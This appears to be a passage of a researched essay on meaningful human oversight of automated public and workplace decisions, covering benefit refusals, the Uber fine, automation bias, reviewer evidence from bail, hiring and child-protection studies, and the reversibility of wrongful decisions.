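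Under the tracking requirement, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose the benefit rules excuse a missed appointment when the claimant was in hospital. A tester can take a file with a missed appointment, add only a hospital stay on that date, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does not, the system fails to track a reason the legislature considered important.

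Under the tracing requirement, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must both understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. This is easy to fail in a large organisation. The data scientist may understand the model but see refusals as the caseworkers' responsibility, while the caseworkers accept that responsibility but do not understand the model, so nobody meets both conditions.

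By this standard, a fully automated fee calculator could be under meaningful human control, while a scoring tool whose results are reviewed by an inattentive official might not be. The account usefully directs attention to design. Its weakness, from a claimant's point of view, is that a system designed to respond to the right reasons in general can still fail to do so in an unusual case, with nobody there to notice.

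### Making a decision or correcting it

Laux sorts overseers by when they can affect the result. First-degree overseers, such as a judge who reads a risk score before ruling on bail, help make the decision and so can change the initial outcome. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct a decision after it is made.

EU rules on online content rely heavily on human review after the decision. A platform may remove a post using software alone, but it must involve qualified staff if the user complains (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Correcting a mistake late is tolerable for most holiday videos but much worse for a benefit, because a claimant can miss the rent before anyone corrects the refusal. Checking a sample of past decisions can also come too late, and the EDPS adds that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their own case.

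The distinction also affects what an overseer needs to know. A doctor using a diagnostic tool has to understand both medicine and the tool, whereas an auditor of the same tool may need statistics more than a medical degree. Their incentives also differ. The doctor may be short of time, and an outside auditor may be lenient with a company that could hire them again.

Laux observes that developers also influence outcomes, for instance by choosing the score above which a system rejects a payment. In the UK, this influence does not count as human involvement in each decision. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the data protection regulator (the ICO), considers recruitment tools that managers and psychologists have helped to configure, and concludes that their work on the model is not enough alone. Someone must be meaningfully involved for every candidate, including those with low scores. If software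 ranks 500 applicants and a manager reads only the top 100, the other 400 have received solely automated rejections.

### What is the person there for?

Correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what that human should do. They identify nine roles. The table applies six of them to a benefits office.

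| Role | What the person does | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Finds that the savings belong to someone else | The full file, time and power to change the result |
| Justificatory | Explains the refusal in terms of the claimant's circumstances | Knowledge of the actual grounds |
| Dignitary | Hears the claimant out | A conversation before the decision |
| Accountability | Answers for refusals to a court or minister | Control over staffing and the system |
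| Friction | Slows down a mass suspension of payments | A compulsory pause or a limit on batch size |
| Interface | Helps a claimant who cannot use the website | Patience and availability, but no override |

A design that suits one role can undermine another. The friction role works because it slows decisions down, so a manager who measures it by cases per hour will conclude that it is failing. Someone in the interface role can be excellent at the job without any power over the decision. But if the agency tells a court that this person is a safeguard against wrong refusals, it is claiming a corrective role that nobody performs.

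The different roles also require different evidence. An agency can test a corrective reviewer by counting the errors they catch and the errors they introduce. That count would not settle whether a claimant who could lose their home should be able to speak to someone, because being heard has some value even when it does not change the result. If a statute requires only "human review", an inspector cannot tell which test to apply.

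### A caseworker reviewing benefit refusals

Suppose an agency's software proposes 700 refusals a day, and a caseworker must confirm or reject each one. One proposal is based on the €18,000 in a claimant's bank account, which is over the €16,000 savings limit. But the account is joint, and €12,000 of the money belongs to the claimant's mother, so the refusal is wrong even though the software read the balance correctly.

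If the screen shows only "Refuse, 94%" and a large green button, the caseworker has no reason to hesitate. The EDPS notes that even a colour can nudge people towards accepting a result. A better screen would show the rule, the balance, the source of that figure and the claimant's letter, which mentions the mother. It would also let the caseworker correct the amount and recalculate. But it should not show everything, because too much information makes a reviewer's job harder.

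The order in which a caseworker sees the file and the software's proposal also matters. A person who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the evidence that supports it. The caseworker could instead read the file and record a provisional view before seeing the proposal. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to reduce this effect, though it also makes them like the system less. The agency could also use the recorded views to count how often staff change their minds after seeing the proposal.

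Reading every file afresh takes time, and saving time may be why the agency bought the software. If a careful review takes twelve minutes, one caseworker can do 35 in a seven-hour day, and 700 refusals a day need 20 caseworkers. With only five, each refusal gets three minutes. The agency could hire more caseworkers or have the software propose fewer refusals. If it keeps the three-minute reviews, it should not describe them as careful.

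Targets for completed cases can undo all of this by making the most careful caseworkers look the slowest. Suppose confirming a refusal takes the full twelve minutes, but rejecting one takes fifteen minutes more because the caseworker must write a report. A caseworker who finds four errors in a day spends an extra hour on them and completes 30 cases instead of 35. Requiring the same short written reason whether the caseworker agrees or disagrees would remove most of this penalty.

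The EDPS describes staff in Australia's national Robodebt scheme who in theory had the power and understanding to question debt notices, but whose performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A target for how often caseworkers disagree with the system would be no better, because they could meet it by overturning correct refusals.

How an agency treats caseworkers who disagree with the system may matter more than anything on their screens. In the Polish job centres that sorted unemployed people into profiles, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to the profiles because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Counsellors under those managers formally had causal power but had very little in practice. A deployer that wants its reviewers to be able to disagree should let their decisions take effect without a supervisor's approval, at least when the change favours the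 claimant, and should not penalise them if the system later turns out to have been right.

### Uber's missing and symbolic reviewers

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced the largest penalty so far for a lack of human involvement, a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators. A French human rights organisation took the complaints to France's regulator, which passed them to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

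The Dutch regulator found that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare, or for low customer ratings, and that persistently low ratings led to automatic permanent removal. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch regulator also held that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a maximum of 4%.

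Uber has appealed the decision, so there is no final judgment. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the company's claims that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent removals, and that its policies included human review and a way to dispute a suspension. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

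The appeal may settle the factual dispute about permanent removals. The figure of 126 is weaker support for Uber than it seems, because it covers one ground in one year and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. It is fairer to question whether a brief suspension affects a driver "significantly". Losing an hour's fares probably does not, but losing two weeks' income could.

The authority found no reviewer at all, so the fine is little guide to how good a reviewer has to be. Two sets of rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023 are more useful. In the case of the four Uber drivers, the company said that members of its risk team had examined the files and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court rejected it for three of the drivers, because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge those staff had. It found the human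 contribution little more than symbolic.

The related case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain, concerned what drivers could learn about its systems. The court treated Ola's automated fraud scores and earnings profiles as decisions under Article 22, months before the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of credit scores in the SCHUFA case.

Under the Uber ruling, the company must prove that its reviewers did something. This fits with the European guidelines on Article 22, under which a deployer cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement" (quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*, a 2025 Dutch regulatory document). After the consultation, the Dutch authority developed guidelines on meaningful intervention, which Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* announced in July 2025. In practice,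 a deployer needs records of who reviewed a case, what that person looked at and how long it took. The EDPS would go further and have deployers presume that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on the system's recommendation.

### Informed and independent reviewers in the UK

The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in its September 2026 report that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). Under the committee's test, the reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

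This test is stricter than asking whether somebody looked at the case. A caseworker who sees "Refuse, 94%" before opening the file would struggle to show that the number had not shaped the conclusion. But the test is only a recommendation, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government had made no commitments by its deadline to respond.

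English public law already has a duty that covers some of the same failures. Under the *Tameside* duty, a public decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. The duty is named after a case that began in 1976, when the education secretary ordered a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools. The House of Lords ruled against the minister, and Lord Diplock set out the duty in his speech.

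The official should ask how much of the money in the joint bank account belongs to the claimant. An official who adopts the software's answer without following up the letter about the mother has arguably failed to take reasonable steps. This duty applies whether the software decides or only advises, so an agency cannot avoid it by showing that a person was meaningfully involved.

But *Tameside* offers limited protection. It binds only public bodies, so it doesn't help someone turned down by a bank or an employer. Courts largely let the decision-maker choose how much to inquire, and intervene only when the inquiry was unreasonably thin. An agency with 700 refusals a day can argue that a short check was reasonable for most of them. The claimant also has to bring a judicial review, which few people on benefits can afford without help.

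### Rules for employers and platforms

Legislators have begun to write more specific duties for the use of AI at work. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* reports that some American bills forbid employers to rely "solely" on AI, others require a human to be the "final" decision-maker, and others require "review", "meaningful review" or "oversight". An employer could satisfy the first two requirements by having a manager sign a list of dismissals without examining the individual cases.

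California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader bill by the same state senator, Jerry McNerney. The law targets employers that discipline or dismiss workers based on an automated system's output. McNerney has presented it as a requirement for human oversight and independent verification. Verification is the more valuable of the two. If software reports that a delivery driver stood idle for forty minutes, a reviewer might verify this by checking the traffic records or asking the driver, but not by rereading the report.

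The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. It also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision. The directive protects them from dismissal and discipline for overriding decisions, which Article 26(2) of the AI Act does not. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

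If these rules had been in force in 2018, Uber could not have defended its fraud suspensions by saying that they were brief, because the directive covers suspensions as well as permanent removals. But a platform that wants to block a driver within seconds of a reported assault now needs somebody on duty through the night to do it. The directive does not specify how long that person must spend on the decision. A night worker who approves every proposed suspension would count as the required human, but a court would still have to decide whether that worker had the competence and authority the directive also requires.

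The deadline for putting the directive into national law has passed, but a driver's protection still depends on the country. A directive binds states, and a person generally can't invoke it directly against a private company. Where a government is late, national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Until that government acts, a driver who loses an account may have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR instead.

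## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Legislators began requiring human oversight before there was much evidence that it works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers on particular risk tools. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that officials could depart from the output, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Few cited any research on whether people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green reviewed that research and concluded that people mostly cannot.

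The survey describes the rules before the EU adopted the AI Act, and much of the research it draws on concerns simple scores and older kinds of automation. Its criticisms still apply to a good deal of current law. A restriction on solely automated decisions changes nothing in a courtroom or a child welfare office, where a person already makes the final decision. Officials who are free to override a system often override it in the wrong cases. None of the seven documents that required meaningful input defined it.

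Researchers distinguish two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, a caseworker does nothing because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, the caseworker follows a wrong output even though the file contradicts it. During trials of live facial recognition in London, police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. But people also reject good advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions often detained defendants whom a tool had recommended for release, and were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

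Green also sees a contradiction in the job itself. An agency usually buys a system because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction of their own. If officials trust a system only on condition that people override it often, Green argues, they should improve it or stop using it. (Green would also make agencies publish evidence that their form of oversight works and win public approval before adopting a system.)

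### When review adds more errors than it removes

Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar operators in the 1950s, gives a simple way to see how a conscientious reviewer can make results worse. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. After review, the error rate is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review therefore reduces errors only if

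*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

In an example with invented figures, a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 300 wrong. Reviewers catch half of the errors, which leaves 150, but they also wrongly override 5% of the 9,700 correct decisions, which adds 485. The agency ends up with 635 errors, more than twice as many as it started with. Review would reduce the total only if reviewers wrongly overrode less than about 1.5% of the correct decisions.

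An agency can apply the inequality to its own records by checking whether more than half of the overrides are right. A reviewer who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, and so overrides both at the same rate, helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

Reviewing fewer cases can give a better result. Suppose the agency can flag 1,000 doubtful cases, and these contain 180 of the 300 errors. The same reviewers catch 90 errors and add 41, so the total falls to 251. With *d* at 50% and *f* at 5%, review reduces the number of errors wherever more than about 9% of outputs are wrong. The error rate is 18% among the flagged cases and 1.3% among the other 9,000. The gain is modest, though, and nobody reviews the 120 errors outside the flagged group.

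Some errors may be worse than others, but an error count weights them equally. If all 10,000 decisions are refusals of benefit, full review spares 150 people a wrongful refusal but pays 485 people who do not qualify. An agency could reasonably accept that if it thinks a wrongful refusal does more than about three times the harm of a wrongful payment. It should then defend the review as a choice to be generous, because the review does not improve accuracy.

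### Hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on professional reviewers. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

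One group worked alone. A second had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system was advising them, and warned the third group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how much people relied on the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed it in about 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either system every time. The researchers therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

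Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Participants working alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system, and with the generic system participants discriminated against women instead. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair system did not remove bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences mattered just as much with advice as without it. So the reviewers resisted good advice but still absorbed some of the bias in the bad advice.

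The stakes in this experiment were a few euros, and a loan officer who has a manager and worries about default rates might behave differently. But in follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, which gives little reason to expect more resistance at work.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a recruiter could look at a list of candidates suggested by AI before searching a database of CVs, or go straight to the search. The researchers compared how often men and women were selected, taking qualifications into account. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and those who looked at the AI's suggestions before searching for more candidates produced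 the fairest lists.

Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from its recruiters, whereas participants in the Commission's experiment saw each applicant's gender. Jobindex recruiters can also add people the AI missed, which gives them more power than the experiment's participants, who chose between two applicants. The Jobindex result is weaker evidence of cause, because recruiters decided when to consult the list, partly based on how hard the vacancy looked to fill. It also concerns gender balance among the people contacted, and Jobindex does not know who got the job.

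### Judges and risk scores

American bail decisions offer the most evidence, because the courts later learn whether a released defendant missed a hearing or was arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

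A judge who releases more people will see more of them reoffend, even if that judge assesses risk as well as other judges do. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. To do this, they had to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, they could base this estimate on the records of judges who released nearly everyone in a given range of scores.

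On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by picking their overrides at random.

The two groups had similar experience and politics and overrode the algorithm about equally often, but they used different information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to things the score left out, such as drug problems, mental health and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors, including race, and were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overreacted to unrelated events, releasing fewer people after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting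 trial, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research.

Letting only the best 10% of judges override the system would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify them reliably, even with thousands of cases. A benefits office with a dozen reviewers would find it even harder to identify its best ones.

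A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests that the machine would not do better alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 25% when the judge had. Seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate. Yet following the tool in every case would generally have been worse than leaving the judge alone, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Replacing the judge with a language model gave a similarly poor result, though today's models are much stronger than those of 2024.

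The studies disagree partly because they measured performance differently. The Wisconsin study counted unnecessary bail as an error, so a tool that was harsher than the judge scored worse. Angelova and her colleagues held the release rate constant, which removed harshness from the comparison and left only the ability to rank people by risk. A tool that ranks defendants well but has a badly chosen cut-off would do well in their study and badly in the Wisconsin one. The Wisconsin trial also studied only one judge, who may have been one of the better judges.

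In Utah, the same tool was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial there of 9,855 cases, which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Among defendants for whom the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges required cash from about 80% when they had not seen the recommendation and about 72% when they had. Each jurisdiction uses its own rules to convert the tool's scores into recommendations, so the tool can be too harsh in one county but not in another.

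Imai and colleagues also question what counts as an error in such studies. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without conditions, not whether bail would change that. Some people would stay out of trouble with or without bail, some would reoffend either way, and for some, bail makes reoffending more likely. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant because bail would do no good departs from the recommendation but doesn't necessarily make a mistake.

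Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this literature and found that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found that judges often override the tools, with little evidence on when that helps. They also report that, given one defendant who later reoffended or missed court and one who did neither, six pretrial tools scored the first higher between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That leaves many errors for a good reviewer to catch, which makes the poor record of most judges in the mid-Atlantic study more striking.

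### Child protection workers who improved on the score

The strongest evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a randomised trial at an American child protection agency with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 showing how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The workers consulted the score in at least 73% of those decisions and could ignore it.

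Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score than in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Workers with the score also investigated fewer of the Black children it rated as low-risk. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income appeared to halve, but these estimates were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

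The social workers did not choose which families to investigate by score alone. The score summarised a family's past, and the notes of their meetings suggest that this freed them to discuss what had changed, such as who was now living in the home. Their gains were largest on complicated reports. They also had information that the algorithm lacked and, unlike a bail judge reading a file, discussed each case with colleagues.

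The trial shows directly that the score helped the workers. The evidence that the workers improved on the score is less direct, because no agency would let an algorithm decide alone which children to visit. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened under such a rule and found that workers with the score probably prevented more harm and treated groups more equally than the algorithm would have alone. An earlier study of a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Green cites that study as an exception to the general pattern.

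In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a pattern that fits most of these results. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer needs something to contribute, such as a conversation with the family or a document the system never received. A reviewer who sees only the system's inputs, and is less skilled at weighing them, will mostly add errors.

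### What helps reviewers and what does not

Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the output is one of the best-supported ways to help them catch mistakes. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that techniques of this kind reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking hard, so it may not reach the reviewers who need it most. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that people predicting students' grades stuck less closely to a wrong suggestion when they had longer to decide. Both were online experiments with members of the public, and neither shows how much a caseworker with a queue of files would gain.

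The practice of planting errors comes from airport security, where software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage. An agency could do the same with invented claims that contain known mistakes. This would give reviewers practice and let the agency measure *d* without reinvestigating every case. The agency should also plant correct outputs to measure *f*. Otherwise, a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

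Giving reviewers feedback is a plausible remedy, but there is less direct evidence for it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases, though the experiment did not test this. Feedback would also be hard to provide in a benefits office, which cannot tell a wrong refusal from a correct one if the claimant never appeals.

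Several studies that Green reviews found that explanations did not help people use predictions better, and some found that explanations made people trust wrong advice more. In one experiment, showing people how a model worked made them worse at noticing its mistakes. Training can reduce automation bias but not remove it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. These findings raise doubts about Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies heavily on reviewers understanding the system and being aware of automation bias.

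Checking every decision is not a good solution either. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers marked by AI, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline marks. These were design workshops, so they show what reviewers find bearable but do not establish which method catches more errors.

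An agency has to test the reviewer and the system together, whatever method it chooses. Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, points out in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022) that rules often require a person to decide but then test only the algorithm for accuracy and bias. Removing gender from a model's inputs, for example, may fail to reduce discrimination, or even increase it, if the person using the model is biased. The test also has to be designed carefully. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Wisconsin data to show that a trial's design can change the measured effect of advice on judges.

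### Fewer errors, harder to find

More accurate systems make the reviewer's job harder. The table varies only the system's accuracy; the illustrative reviewer still catches half of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs.

| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors after full review | Highest *f* at which review still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 950 | 5.6% |
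| 3% | 300 | 635 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 545 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 505 | 0.05% |

Real reviewers would catch a smaller share of mistakes as mistakes became rarer, because people get worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Later work by the same group found that much of the change came from people becoming less willing to report a target, which also reduced false alarms. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced the misses.

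A reviewer of a very accurate system may therefore override almost nothing, which keeps *f* low but leaves most of the errors in place. That might be the right response to such low odds of error, but it does little to protect the ten people in 10,000 whom the system gets wrong, and the agency should not tell a court that somebody checked their cases.

In Dell'Acqua's experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters learned to work better with their AI when its quality was low, an effect driven by the more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua concludes that getting the most from people and AI together may require a worse AI. This is hard to defend for rights-affecting decisions. If an agency replaced a system that made 300 errors with one that made 1,000 to keep its staff alert, the staff would have to catch 700 errors, and add none, just to get back to 300. Planted errors can keep reviewers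 alert without putting any real claimant at risk, provided that staff remove those errors before any decision takes effect.

As systems become more accurate, there is also more reason to review only selected cases. But choosing those cases gets harder, because a larger share of the remaining mistakes may have high confidence scores. Besides referring listed types of case to staff, an agency could ask the people affected for information the system lacks. For instance, it could ask every claimant facing refusal whether the figures are right.

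### Proving automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make it possible for reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a psychological bias, but they doubt it will be easy to enforce. The bias occurs at the deployer, where workload, motivation and management help to cause it. A provider can put a warning on the screen but cannot control how much time the reviewer has for each file.

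Another obstacle is that proving automation bias affected a decision requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, which Laux and Ruschemeier think is difficult or impossible to establish for many decisions. The record is the same whether a caseworker agrees with the system because it is right or out of habit.

Statistics are more useful for assessing a whole office than for assessing one claimant's case. An agency could withhold the recommendation in a random sample of cases, as the Wisconsin researchers did. If caseworkers who see a recommendation to refuse turn down 30% of claims, and caseworkers who handle similar claims without seeing it turn down 12%, the recommendation clearly influences them. Whether that influence is a bias depends on whether the extra refusals are wrong, so the agency would still have to re-examine a sample of them carefully. A claimant who proved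 all this would have shown only that the recommendation made refusal more likely in general.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being written for the AI Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the bias instead of only requiring awareness of it. Because no one can establish a reviewer's state of mind, a standard could, for instance, require deployers to measure how often reviewers accept planted errors.

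### Who gets the blame

When nobody can show why a reviewer missed an error, it is easy to blame the reviewer. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash to protect the driver, because the blame they absorb protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

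Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. Green recounts that representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool.

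Fear of blame also affects reviewers' decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default that decision-makers are reluctant to depart from, as when a judge hesitates to release someone with a high score. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases, and found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. The likely reason is that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice carries less of the blame if the release goes wrong. In a benefits office where the software recommends refusal, the same incentive would work against claimants.

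An employer can fairly discipline a caseworker who never opens the files, but it is harder to justify disciplining one who misses errors at the rate expected from the agency's own tests. If those tests show that reviewers catch half of 300 errors, managers who keep the arrangement have accepted that 150 will get through. Punishing the person who missed one of them does not address the other 149.

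## Can a wrong decision be undone?

If reviewers catch only half of 300 wrong decisions, the people affected by the other 150 depend on someone correcting them later. "Reversal" can mean several things, and an agency may do some of them without helping the affected person much.

Suppose an agency stops paying a tenant her monthly benefit of €900 on 1 March because its software has attributed a stranger's wages to her. She cannot pay the rent, and on 20 August bailiffs evict her and her son under a court order. On 1 September a tribunal annuls the agency's decision. Two days later, the agency corrects its database and pays her the missing €5,400.

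| What needs reversing | Who can do it | Position in September |
|---|---|---|
| The record | Agency staff | Corrected |
| The decision in law | The agency, a tribunal or a court | Annulled from 1 March |
| The effects on her life | The landlord, the school and lenders, as well as the agency | Home lost, son at a new school |
| The system's place in the agency | Senior managers or ministers | Still matching people to strangers' wages |

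The record was properly corrected and the decision annulled, but the tenant is still homeless. Annulling the agency's decision does not cancel the eviction order, because the landlord sued over rent that really was unpaid. If another family has since moved into the flat, the landlord cannot give it back to her without evicting them.

An agency can withdraw a system and leave its decisions in force. For 22 months, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to make fraud findings without human involvement. *The Reversal Gap* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the state restored human review for new cases in August 2015, but that existing fraud records, debts and wage deductions remained. One claimant alleged, in an account no trial had tested, that she learned of a finding against her more than a year late and that she was later evicted over unpaid rent.

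Software engineers usually use "rollback" to mean restoring data to an earlier state. An AI agent can restore a file it has edited but cannot take back a letter that a claimant has read. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described how agents use tools and 37 how operators monitor them, but only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action and one how to challenge it. Companies may have recovery tools that they do not describe publicly, so the audit measures only what outsiders can check.

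*Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) calls harm "effectively irreversible" when nobody can restore an equivalent position within a period useful for governance. The paper discusses misinformation, defamation and job losses, but the definition also fits an eviction. A tenant may not find a similar flat for three years, and by then her son may have left school.

### Why reversibility has a value

David Collingridge advised societies to prefer technologies they can correct later. He did not think better forecasting could replace that caution, because the effects that matter most are often unexpected. One of his cases was lead in petrol. By the time evidence of harm had built up, manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around leaded petrol, so removing the lead was slow and expensive.

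A benefits office can get stuck in the same way. In its first month with a scoring tool, it can return to the old procedure in a day. Five years later, it knows much more about the tool's faults but can do less about them, because the staff who knew the old procedure have left and other departments' software uses the scores.

Economists reached a related result in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area, and Claude Henry separately studied irreversible investments. A developer who leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but cannot restore it after flooding it. If better information may arrive in the meantime, someone who relies only on today's average estimates will choose the irreversible option too often. This is true even if they do not mind risk, because waiting lets them use what they learn.

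Stopping a benefit can cause irreversible harm if the missed payment leads to an eviction. Waiting for someone to check the file is therefore useful, because the check may show that the benefit should continue. Waiting has no such value if nobody will carry out the check.

### When waiting costs less

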